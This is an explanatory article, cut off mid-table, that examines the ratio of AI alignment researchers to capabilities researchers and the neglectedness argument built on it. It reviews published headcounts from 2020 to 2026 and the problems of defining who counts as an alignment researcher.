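# The Ratio of Alignment Researchers to Capabilities Researchers as an Argument from Neglectedness

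## The claim and the argument built on it

AI alignment research is technical work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe by acting against human intentions. People who want more of it often compare the few hundred researchers who do it with the far larger number who make AI systems more capable, and conclude that one more person in alignment would do an unusual amount of good. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the comparison its usual form in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), a post on his blog For Our Posterity. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) He compared 300 alignment researchers worldwide with "plausibly 100,000" people doing capabilities research in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. That is about 300 capabilities researchers for each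 alignment researcher (300:1).

Both figures were rough, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged. He took the 300 from a then-recent estimate of full-time technical AI safety researchers, which he found plausible "if we're counting generously". He based the 100,000 on the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning, reasoning that since some 30,000 people had attended that one event, the whole field might well have 100,000 or more. He described these people as capabilities researchers in one sentence and as everyone working on machine learning and AI in another.

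He also guessed at numbers inside the companies that build the most advanced systems, where the imbalance was smaller. OpenAI had about 7 people on its scalable alignment team out of some 400 employees. DeepMind had perhaps 10 to 20 out of more than 1,000. Anthropic had 20 to 30 people working on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) out of somewhat over 100. These figures compare alignment staff with all employees, including those who do no research.

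Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compared the two workforces before Aschenbrenner did. He made the comparison in a 2022 Twitter thread answering people who thought that AI safety already had as many workers as it could use. Todd counted about ten groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 in all, up from about 30 in 2017. He estimated that more than 100,000 people worked on capabilities. His ratio is therefore at least 1,000:1, over three times Aschenbrenner's, and the whole difference comes from their estimates of the number of alignment researchers.

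People still publish ratios of this kind. In March 2026 Olson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column that also ran in the Indian newspaper Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about one in thirty. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, made the count for her by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people with generic job titles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her the number was too low but declined to supply a better one. Olson's one in thirty is a much larger share than Aschenbrenner's one in three hundred, but she divided by all staff at four companies and he divided by a whole research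 field, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how the ratio changed between 2023 and 2026. She used her ratio as evidence about whether the companies mean what they say about safety, and did not give advice about where to work.

### Alignment work and capabilities work

Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable. One of Aschenbrenner's examples is the skip connection. Training adjusts every layer of a neural network using a correction signal that travels back from the last layer to the first, and in a deep network this signal tends to fade on the way. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). This gives the signal a direct path back, which made deeper networks trainable. Aschenbrenner lists the skip connection among the biggest breakthroughs in deep learning and also calls tricks of its type "dumb hacks". It helps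 a network learn whatever its builders want it to learn, whether or not they have chosen well.

The alignment example Aschenbrenner praises most is a prototype method for detecting whether a model is being honest. Companies already steer their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Aschenbrenner imagines a later model, "GPT-7", that proposes a long and complicated series of actions and computer code for running a business. The owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any law, but no human can follow it well enough to check, and asking the model only helps if its answer is honest. The prototype is unsupervised, meaning it does not need people to label the right answers first, so it might keep working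 when people can no longer label them. He calls the general problem of controlling systems too capable for humans to supervise "scalable alignment".

Most people who count the field use the term "technical AI safety" instead of alignment, and they include more than the honesty example suggests. The organisations in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, one of the more recent counts, also work on security, interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do). Much of that work concerns people deliberately misusing AI as well as AI systems that go against their makers' intentions.

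Counts of this sort are usually given in full-time equivalents, or FTEs. Two people who each spend 20 hours a week on alignment make one FTE. The unit measures effort, so it suits estimates of how much work a problem receives. Aschenbrenner's 300 are full-time researchers, but his 100,000 is a guess at the number of people, regardless of how much of their week they spend on research.

### Neglectedness and marginal value

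The step from these numbers to career advice depends on an idea from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and working time do the most good. They commonly compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance, which some call scale, is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how much progress additional work would make on it. Neglectedness is how little effort it already receives, and effective altruists use it as a clue to how much a newcomer would add. The three factors multiply, so a problem that scores very low on one is a poor choice however well it scores on the others.

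Aschenbrenner does not use these terms, but he makes a claim about each. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 20 years at about 5%, which he considers enormous. He is optimistic about tractability. He thinks alignment is a machine learning problem that researchers can now run experiments on. He also thinks the field's slow progress so far is almost no evidence against tractability, since the same quantity and quality of effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. He cites the 300:1 ratio as evidence of neglect.

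Some of his readers disputed the middle claim, arguing that people, companies and states want incompatible things, so no system could be aligned with all of humanity even in principle. If they are right, the small number of alignment researchers is no reason to join them, because adding people would not make an impossible task possible. Aschenbrenner's target was narrower. He wanted AI systems to reliably do what their operators ask. Other readers defended a similarly modest aim, saying that a very powerful system that followed the will of almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome. How much the field's neglect matters therefore depends on what one thinks the field is trying to do.

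Marginal value is the good that one additional unit of effort does. Average value is the good done by all the effort so far, divided by the number of units. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 researchers have together cut the probability of catastrophe by three percentage points, an average of a hundredth of a point each. The 301st researcher might add much less if the others have already taken the promising projects, or much more if a stalled team needs her skills. Someone choosing a career needs the marginal figure, which is nearly always harder to observe.

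Neglectedness is a proxy for the marginal value of an additional person's work. When few people work on a problem, easy discoveries probably remain and good projects lack staff. As more people join, a newcomer is more likely to repeat what others would have done anyway. How fast marginal value falls as a field grows depends on the assumed curve of returns, and different curves give very different answers for a field of 300 people.

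### The argument in five steps

Written out, the reasoning that people build on the ratio runs as follows.

1. Alignment researchers number a few hundred.
2. Capabilities researchers number about 100,000.
3. So alignment gets far too small a share of research effort.
4. Extra effort on an under-supplied problem has high marginal value.
5. So one more capable person should choose alignment.

This five-step argument is a reconstruction. Aschenbrenner's conclusion goes beyond career advice. He wants the best machine learning researchers in the world to take up the problem, with billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into use. He also says that the numbers affected him less than reading the research did, because he found so little of it aimed at the core difficulty. But people mostly repeat the ratio, and a reader who sees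 only that has to supply something like these five steps to get from it to a decision.

The first two steps are headcounts, which better data could correct. The third brings in a judgement, since a share can be too small only by some standard of what it ought to be, and the headcounts don't provide one. The fourth moves from how much effort there is to what more of it would achieve. The last is about an individual, and it holds only if that person would be good at alignment research and has nothing better to do, which is why it includes the word "capable". Aschenbrenner had in mind experienced machine learning researchers, whose alternative was often capabilities work itself, but many who quote his ratio are addressing students who could go into medicine or the civil service.

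### Small field, or small share

The five steps combine two arguments, either of which could be sound when the other is not. The first is that valuable work must remain undone because the alignment field is small in absolute terms, with only a few hundred people working on an important problem. The second is that safety will fall behind because the field is small relative to capabilities, with 300 times as many people advancing AI as trying to make it safe.

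In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours makes the absolute argument on its own. It cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, says this may be an undercount, and gives its own estimate of "a few thousand" for the most serious risks. It then compares that figure with the staff of organisations working on other good causes. The environmental group Nature Conservancy alone employs 3,000 to 4,000 people, and the World Health Organisation more than 8,000. From this 80,000 Hours concludes that each additional person working on AI risk can make a bigger difference. The comparison leaves out capabilities researchers, so a change in their number would not affect this argument from neglect.

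The relative argument is that alignment research is in a race with capabilities research. Alignment methods have to be ready by the time systems arrive that humans cannot supervise, and capabilities researchers make those systems arrive sooner. On this view, 300 alignment researchers might be plenty if there were 1,000 capabilities researchers, but far too few if there were 100,000.

Changes in the number of researchers can affect the relative and absolute arguments differently. If alignment grows from 300 researchers to 600 while capabilities grows from 100,000 to 200,000, the ratio is still about 333:1, so the relative argument is as strong as before. The absolute argument is weaker, because the alignment field has doubled and some of its undone work is now under way. If alignment instead stays at 300 and someone shows that only 10,000 of the 100,000 capabilities researchers really advance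 AI capabilities, the ratio drops to about 33:1 and the relative argument becomes much weaker. The absolute argument is unaffected, because the alignment field is the same size.

The two arguments need different evidence. To test the absolute argument, a critic would look at how quickly returns to alignment research diminish and whether the field can make good use of another person. To test the relative argument, the critic would have to decide who counts as a capabilities researcher, then show that capabilities progress undoes or outruns alignment progress, which a headcount alone cannot establish.

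Reasoning from the ratio and reasoning from the absolute size of the field can also lead to different practical advice. A researcher who leaves capabilities work to retire improves the ratio but adds nothing to alignment. One who moves from capabilities to alignment, as Aschenbrenner urged, improves the ratio and adds to alignment. The difference is sharper for training programmes, because some of their graduates go on to work on capabilities. Defenders of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, have answered that worry with hypothetical figures. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and the programme sends 500 graduates to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This defence assumes that the ratio is the thing to improve. Someone who reasons from the absolute size of the field would credit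 the programme with 500 new safety researchers but would still have to ask how much harm the other 500 do.

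## Published counts of alignment researchers

Both the absolute and the relative argument need a figure for the number of alignment researchers, but nobody keeps a register of them. Most published figures are organisational counts, made by listing the organisations the counter knew of, guessing how many people at each did the relevant work, and adding up the guesses. The counts for technical work rise from about 50 in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because later counters knew of more organisations.

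### The first figures

In 2022 Stephen McAleese, who later wrote *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, collected existing estimates while making his own count. A Vox article had reported that about 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2020, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 for 2021. In 2022 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave 100 to 200, and a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish, gave about 150. Todd's figure of 100, from his Twitter thread, was similar. McAleese concluded that most people accepted a number on the order of 100.

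Of roughly 2,000 highly engaged members of the effective altruism movement in 2021, about 450 were working on AI safety. That is more than four times the number of technical researchers in the presentation, but both figures could be right, because people also work on AI safety by studying policy, making grants or running organisations.

Until December 2022, 80,000 Hours staff used a higher estimate of 300 FTEs working to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally severe and permanent loss of control over the future. About 200 of these did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. The estimator spent three or four hours on the estimate and thought there was a 90% chance that the true total was between 100 and 1,500.

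Rice's *AI Watch* is a public database of people who have held positions at organisations connected with AI safety. A listing shows that someone belongs to this community or works somewhere that does, and Rice warns that it is not a judgement on whether the work makes AI safer. As of its last update, in June 2024, the site covered 155 organisations and 9,061 positions, and for 8,149 of those positions the relation to AI safety was unknown. The entry for OpenAI had 363 names, including Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer. Estimating the number of alignment researchers from this database therefore requires guessing what fraction of each organisation's names to count.

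The database also had gaps. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post complained that the database left out several active alignment researchers and organisations such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center. So a count made from it could be too high, because it lists people who do other work or have left, or too low, because it omits some alignment researchers.

### McAleese's 2022 count

McAleese made his own list of organisations and gave a low, middle and high estimate of the number of researchers at each. He most trusted web pages that named an organisation's researchers, then what people who worked there told him, then the authorship of publications and forum posts, and finally LinkedIn's staff estimates. He counted anyone working on AI safety as a researcher, including engineers and analysts. He estimated that there were about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical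 work such as governance and policy. Aschenbrenner also used 300 in his ratio the following year.

McAleese's readers corrected his list in public, which shows how uncertain the individual guesses were. For Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, his range was 5 to 15 people, with a middle guess of 10. He cut the middle guess to 4 after a reader said they had heard that Epoch had about three. He also doubled his guesses for DeepMind and OpenAI from 5 to 10 each. One reader went through the non-technical organisations and thought that the total, then 93, should be about 55. McAleese removed two organisations that had no full-time researchers, lowered some of his other guesses, and added a grantmaker and a row for people elsewhere, which kept his total at about 100.

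He had originally counted people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, as a separate group, but a reader pointed out that many of them worked at places he had already counted. He then looked up everyone who had posted there in about six months and estimated that about 80 people did technical work outside the organisations he had listed, as independent researchers, academics or trainees in programmes such as MATS. These 80 make up more than a quarter of his 300, and his 2025 count has no row for such people.

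McAleese thought the true figure might be higher than 300 because he had probably missed some groups. He also said that a cautious reader should still take 100 as the right order of magnitude.

### Combining three estimates

In January 2023 Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours announced a replacement for the charity's figure of 300. He wanted to count only time spent directly on reducing existential risk from AI, so he left out people still training for such work, engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but had another main purpose, and research on other harms from AI that might indirectly reduce that risk.

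Hilton made three estimates. For the first, he went through the organisations in *AI Watch* and judged how many people at each worked directly on the problem. For the second, he adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech, which includes a share of ordinary academic research. For the third, he took McAleese's 2022 count and made small changes to how it classified organisations.

| Starting point | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
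|---|---|---|
| *AI Watch* | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese 2022 | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

He combined them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root.

- Technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312
- Governance and strategy: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which Hilton rounded to "around 400", and 312 is about three quarters of it. An ordinary average of the same figures would give 348 and 111, or about 460 in all. The geometric mean is lower because it gives less weight to a single high value such as Leech's 580. It suits quantities that an estimator is as likely to overstate by a factor of two as to understate by a factor of two. Hilton assumed errors of this kind when he combined the intervals. (In statistical terms, he treated the distributions as roughly lognormal.)

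Hilton's combined 90% interval for all 400 was 200 to 1,000. The figure of 300 technical researchers that people quote from this period is therefore the middle of a wide range, about 150 to 750 if the three-quarters share held at both ends. The estimates of 267 and 312 are close, but that should add less confidence than it seems to, because he built the 312 partly from the 267.

Hilton spent about two days on his estimate. He thought that more work would not improve it enough to affect anyone's decisions, because the data were poor and much of the uncertainty was about whom to include. In his view, a field of 300 and a field of 400 were both highly neglected. This reasoning is fair if the aim is to show that alignment is a small field. It is less useful when the estimate is used to calculate a ratio, because any proportional error in the estimate carries over in full.

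80,000 Hours presented the change from 300 to 400 as a better estimate of the same quantity, rather than as evidence that the field had grown by a third. Plotting the published figures against their dates makes such revisions look like growth.

Hilton also estimated how many people worked in supporting roles, such as operations, using the ratio of all staff to researchers at organisations where *AI Watch* had enough data. His mean was 770 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357, which is so wide that it hardly narrows down the number.

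### The 2025 count

McAleese repeated his count in September 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 70 organisations that do technical work, with 629 FTEs in total. Excluding three that had closed leaves 604 FTEs at 67 organisations, which he rounded to 600. He also estimated about 500 FTEs in non-technical work, for a total of 1,100, the figure 80,000 Hours now cites.

He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that compiles reports from the web, and then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS also gave him data. For each organisation, he checked the team page, LinkedIn, its publications, and the people who had worked on them. He described the resulting number as "an intuitive guess based on this information".

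The printed totals are inconsistent. The table of technical organisations gives a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629. The 645 seems to be left over from an earlier version that listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader noticed the duplicate, and the later table has one row of 30. For non-technical organisations, McAleese gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in the text, but 45 and 489 in the table. These discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

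The ten largest active organisations account for 287 of the 604 FTEs, or nearly half. They are listed below, along with OpenAI, whose count is lower than many readers would expect.

| Organisation | What it is | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests AI models | 50 |
| Anthropic | AI company | 40 |
| METR | Non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided | 31 |
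| Google DeepMind | AI company | 30 |
| Apart Research | Organiser of research events and fellowships | 30 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | 29 |
| MATS | Training programme for alignment researchers | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | University research centre | 20 |
| Apollo Research | Group that tests models for deceptive behaviour | 19 |
| Constellation | AI safety research centre | 18 |
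| OpenAI | AI company | 15 |

Most of the remaining organisations have ten people or fewer. A 50% error in McAleese's count for a university group of four would change the total by two people, while the same error for the UK AI Security Institute would change it by 25. A critic checking the total of 600 should therefore start with the ten or so largest organisations, especially the AI companies, whose staff lists are hardest to see from outside.

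McAleese's estimate of 500 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in non-technical work is less reliable than his estimate of 600 in technical work. The 500 includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law, and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A member of the Leverhulme Centre told McAleese that its staff cover a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of them work on the risks he had in mind. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated the numbers at such places. Only the technical figure belongs in the ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers. Using the combined 1,100 counts lawyers, campaigners and policy analysts as alignment researchers.

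### How fast the field has grown

McAleese fitted growth curves to both of his datasets. In 2022 he found that the number of technical researchers had been growing by about 28% a year and the number of organisations by 14%. In 2025 he found growth of 21% a year for FTEs and 24% for organisations. A field doubles in a little under three years at 28% growth and in a little over three and a half at 21%.

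He didn't know how large each organisation had been in past years, so he made assumptions. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with about one person and grew linearly to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its current size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded, and Anthropic 40 in 2021. The 2025 assumption makes the early counts too high and the growth since then too slow.

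A reader who had been around the field in 2015 noticed the effect. McAleese's model gave about 50 FTEs for that year, but the reader would have guessed at most 30. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and explained the rule that produced it. His table lists five organisations founded by 2015, with 56 FTEs in total, 30 of them at DeepMind. If the true number was 30, the field has grown by about 35% a year over the decade since.

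There are two ways to estimate growth from 2022 to 2025. The rows in the 2025 table for organisations that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, and growth from 386 to 604 is about 16% a year. This is probably too low, because some of those organisations must have been smaller in 2022. Growth from the 300 that McAleese counted in 2022 to 604 is about 26% a year. But his 2022 list had 20 technical organisations and a row for 80 people elsewhere, while the 2025 list had 70 organisations and no such row, so the two totals do not cover the same things. A rate of roughly 20% to 25% fits both calculations, and his fitted 21% falls within that range.

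McAleese's older curve implied 484 technical FTEs in 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later counted. The field may have grown faster than he expected, or he may have found organisations he had previously overlooked, but the comparison can't show which. The older forecast had the field reaching 1,000 technical researchers in about 2028, and extending the 604 at 21% a year gives almost the same date.

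The published totals overstate growth even more for non-technical work. They rose from 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, or 71% a year. At McAleese's fitted rate of about 30% a year, 100 people would have become 220. Much of the difference must come from a longer list of organisations and looser criteria for inclusion. He also counted the researchers who tag themselves with "AI governance" on Google Scholar, who increased from 45 to over 300 in the same three years. This count doesn't depend on his list of organisations, but researchers may also adopt a tag because the subject has become fashionable.

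In March 2024 Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked about the widely repeated claim that only 400 people worked on AI safety. McAleese replied by applying his 28% annual growth rate to the 400 from his 2022 count, which gives about 580 after eighteen months. He suspected that the true number was much higher, because AI safety research at universities had probably grown faster than the new organisations that effective altruists had founded. One reader of his 2025 count thought that alignment research was growing more slowly than capabilities research, which would mean that the ratio between them is getting worse.

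### How many people the 2025 count misses

Several readers thought 604 was too low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against McAleese's 30, and another was surprised that Anthropic's figure was so small. McAleese replied that he had worked from these companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might have underestimated companies that were growing quickly, and that he might have missed many employees who work on safety some of the time, whose hours would add up to many more FTEs.

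A later count at the companies supports this. Glass.ai, the firm that counted safety staff for Olson in 2026, found 119 at Anthropic, according to the version of her column in Mint. That is about three times McAleese's 40, and Anthropic told her that even 119 "materially understates" the number. But Glass.ai used a wider definition, which included people who keep AI tools secure and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. McAleese counted 85 FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, and didn't list xAI. Replacing his 85 with Glass.ai's 373 for all four companies would raise his total from 604 to about 890. This mixes two definitions, so it is only a rough indication of how much the total depends on the company counts.

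Another reader, an academic who works on technical safety, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while many researchers do such work elsewhere without using the label. The reader suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American university programmes that use the phrase "responsible AI". The count also includes some staff at AI safety organisations who do other work, but the reader expected the missing researchers to outnumber them. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who considers herself a language-model researcher and is left out of his count completely, though she divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

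One commenter estimated the size of the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he put the 2016 figure at more than 100. The commenter saw that McAleese had raised his estimates for past years throughout, and suggested that with each update he noticed people who had already been working on the problem for years. If so, the current list is also missing people. Judging by the past revisions, the commenter thought the true number of technical FTEs might be 50% to 100% higher than the 2025 figure, or about 900 to 1,200.

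McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions. He had included more organisations, and he had changed his assumption about their past sizes. Only the first fits the commenter's explanation, but the second is enough to explain the 2016 figure. The 2025 table lists ten organisations founded by 2016, with a total of 108 FTEs at their current sizes. If each had begun with one person and grown steadily, as he assumed in 2022, they would have had about 35 FTEs in 2016. That is below 50, so his old assumption would not have led to an upward revision for that year.

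The figures for 2022 are better evidence, because McAleese also counted that year at the time. His 2025 table includes 39 organisations founded by 2022, about twice as many as he listed then, though some are university groups whose members he may already have put in the row of 80 people elsewhere. The gap in FTEs is smaller. The 2025 table gives 386 for 2022, which is probably inflated, and that is 29% more than his original 300. If the 2025 list is incomplete to the same degree, the true number for 2025 would be about 780. The revisions alone therefore support an undercount of up to about 30%. A larger figure, such as the commenter's 900 to 1,200, also depends on the company staff that Glass.ai found and the academics who don't use the label.

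### Why 80,000 Hours says "a few thousand"

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the charity 80,000 Hours' guide to the danger that AI systems will seek power against human wishes, gives the academic's reason for suspecting that McAleese's total is too low. Its own figure of a few thousand is two to five times his because it includes people at organisations he didn't list and covers a wider set of problems.

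Besides AI systems that act against human intentions, the 80,000 Hours overview of major AI risks includes the possibility that a small group could use AI to seize power, that AI could make biological weapons easier to obtain, that people will create AI systems whose own welfare matters, and that all this could lead to war between great powers. 80,000 Hours notes that not all of the few thousand people it counts focus on power-seeking AI. It doesn't give a range or calculation for the total, or divide it into technical and other work.

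This broad figure suits the charity's comparison with environmental groups, whose staff also do many kinds of work, but it is the wrong figure to compare with 100,000 capabilities researchers. The few thousand people it counts include some who aren't alignment researchers, such as biosecurity analysts who study how AI could help someone build a weapon. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of them are alignment researchers.

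### Counts made in 2026

No one appears to have published a new count of the whole field in 2026. In the spring, people writing about AI safety hiring were still citing the January 2023 estimate as the most recent good one and asking for an update. The closest is Glass.ai's figure of 373, which covers four companies and leaves out universities, government institutes and non-profits.

If McAleese's 21% growth rate held for another year, there would be about 730 technical FTEs by the autumn of 2026, but the rate may have changed. By one estimate from the spring, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical FTEs that McAleese found. Fellowships are short, some fellows already do safety research, and many won't find a permanent post. But if even a quarter of them took full-time research jobs in the field, it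 would nearly double in a year, and curves fitted to data up to 2025 would soon underestimate its size.

### The estimates together

The table below lists the published estimates in order, with the unit used in each. The figures don't form a single series because some include governance work, some cover only certain employers, and some revise an earlier figure for the same period.

| Date | Who made it | What they counted | Figure | Range |
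|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Vox | Full-time technical AI safety researchers | About 50 | None known |
| 2021 | A presentation | Full-time technical alignment researchers | Under 100 | None known |
| 2022 | Effective Altruism Forum post | Full-time technical AI safety researchers | 100 to 200 | As given |
| 2022 | LessWrong post | Full-time technical AI safety researchers | About 150 | None known |
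| 2022 | Todd | Researchers in about ten AI safety groups | About 100 | None known |
| 2022 | 80,000 Hours | FTEs reducing existential risk from AI, technical and governance | 300, about 200 of them technical | 100 to 1,500 |
| 2022 | McAleese | Technical FTEs | 300 | Low and high guesses for each organisation |
| 2022 | McAleese | Non-technical FTEs | 100 | Low and high guesses for each organisation |
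| January 2023 | Hilton, for 80,000 Hours | FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI, technical and governance | About 400, about 312 of them technical | 200 to 1,000 |
| September 2025 | McAleese, in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Technical FTEs at 67 active organisations | 604 | None; a commenter's inference implies 900 to 1,200 |
| September 2025 | McAleese, in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Non-technical FTEs | About 500 | None |
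| After the 2025 count | 80,000 Hours | People working on all major risks from AI | "A few thousand" | None |
| March 2026 | Glass.ai, for Olson | Full-time safety staff at four AI companies, broadly defined | 373 | None; three of the companies called it too low |

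## Who counts as an alignment researcher

Most published counts cover people at organisations that call their work AI safety, but nobody has settled whether that is the right boundary. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, had to write its own definition before it could count AI safety papers, because the subject has no authoritative journal and no category in the main research repositories.

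A count of alignment researchers can be based on employer, aim or topic. A count by employer includes the staff of organisations on a list, as McAleese's did. A count by aim includes people who do research to prevent catastrophe from AI systems that act against human intentions. A count by topic includes everyone who works on, say, interpretability, whatever their reasons.

### Five borderline cases

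A professor who studies robustness, meaning how well a model holds up when its inputs are noisy or have been tampered with, may have no interest in catastrophe and work in a group that appears on no list of alignment organizations. She then doesn't count by employer or by aim. Whether she counts by topic depends on which models she studies. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted conference papers by topic, and classed robustness as safety for large language models but as ordinary reliability for narrow image classifiers. The professor could therefore come to count as a safety researcher by switching from image classifiers to chatbots, with no change in her aims. Interpretability is divided in a similar way. The study classed it as safety if it gave general insight into how models reason, even toy models, and as ethics if it explained AI decisions to the people they affect.

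A company engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is mostly stopping users from misusing a system that would otherwise obey them, which is a different problem from a system that acts against human intentions. But the engineer often works with human feedback, which is also a standard method for steering models in general. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and 31 of them were about improving human feedback. They noted that researchers first developed the method for safety, that it also makes chatbots more helpful, and that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. McAleese based his estimates on organisations' websites, so he would probably have missed an engineer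 on a product team whose work the company's site doesn't mention.

McAleese's count of 604 FTEs includes 100 at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which write safety evaluations. Someone using a stricter definition of alignment research could object that testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon measures a danger without reducing it, and that the danger is misuse, not misalignment. This objection is weaker for Apollo, whose tests look for deceptive behaviour by the model itself.

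McAleese's list also includes university groups of 10 or 15 people around one professor, most of them presumably students. The list therefore counts a PhD student in one of those groups but omits a student with the same thesis topic in an unlisted group. Hilton left out people who were still training for the work. It is reasonable either to count PhD students or to leave them out, because they do research full time while learning how to do it.

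An independent researcher living on a grant easily counts as an alignment researcher if the test is the aim of the work, but has no employer to be listed under. McAleese's 2022 count included some of these researchers among the roughly 80 people outside his listed organisations, but his 2025 list names only a few individuals.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

A professor who studies robustness might help prevent a catastrophe without meaning to. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) argued that academics in adjacent areas contribute on at least the same scale as the dedicated field (safety organisations and independent researchers).

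1. Estimate the pool. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. He left out industry, and also university groups that he already counted in the dedicated field.
2. Estimate what share of their work is relevant to controlling AGI. This takes four guesses: the share of AI work that goes to capabilities (C), the share that goes to the short-term safety of existing systems (S), the share of capabilities work that doubles as short-term safety work (CS), and the share of short-term safety work that also helps with AGI (SL). The relevant share is (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).
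3. Multiply the pool by the relevant share.
4. Cut the result by 80%, on the assumption that this work achieves a fifth as much per unit as work aimed at AGI.

As an invented example, suppose C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.6%. Applied to 93,500 academics, the middle of Leech's range, this gives about 560 people's worth of relevant work, or 112 after the discount, which would roughly equal a dedicated field of about 100.

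SL multiplies both terms, so doubling it doubles the answer, and if short-term safety work doesn't help with AGI at all, the answer is zero. Leech acknowledged this and also warned readers not to trust the averages from his model. His interval was very wide, though its lower end was above zero.

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who now heads Redwood Research, replied that he gave about 30% weight to Leech being roughly right. He thought it more likely that the discount should be much larger, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If so, academics contributed about 43% as much as the dedicated field, and the discount in the invented example would be about 92% instead of 80%.

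Shlegeris also used Leech's own examples against him. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, then two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just ones he had happened across. He agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting researchers, and asked whether anyone had a review of alignment contributions that would make this possible.

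Another commenter, who signed as Vojta, was unsure how much less useful research becomes when the researcher isn't thinking about catastrophe. He would not have been surprised by a loss of 10% or of 98%. Replacing Leech's 80% with those figures would reduce the 560 in the example to between 11 and about 500.

A reader who was bringing AI models into hospital radiology clinics thought Leech had left out too much. He said every company that deploys machine learning struggles with robustness and has a commercial reason to fix it. But he also believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions was irrelevant to existential risk, because it aimed to win users' trust rather than show how models work. Leech agreed that industry mattered more than he had assumed in his model. His final verdict on the post was that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

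Todd pointed out that most problems have neighbouring research that helps a little. One commenter compared counting such research to calling animal welfare well served because many academics study animals. So adding Leech's academics to the alignment count makes alignment look less neglected than, say, animal welfare only if someone makes the same adjustment for animal welfare and it turns out to be smaller.

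### Safety's share of AI papers

Counting papers doesn't require a list of organisations. Silva collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. A more detailed pass then kept the 2,182 in which safety was a main goal, about 3% of all the papers collected.

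*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a similar count of 55,794 papers at the three largest machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS).

| Year | Silva: safety papers at ten conferences | LessWrong count: safety papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not covered | 9 (0.3%) |
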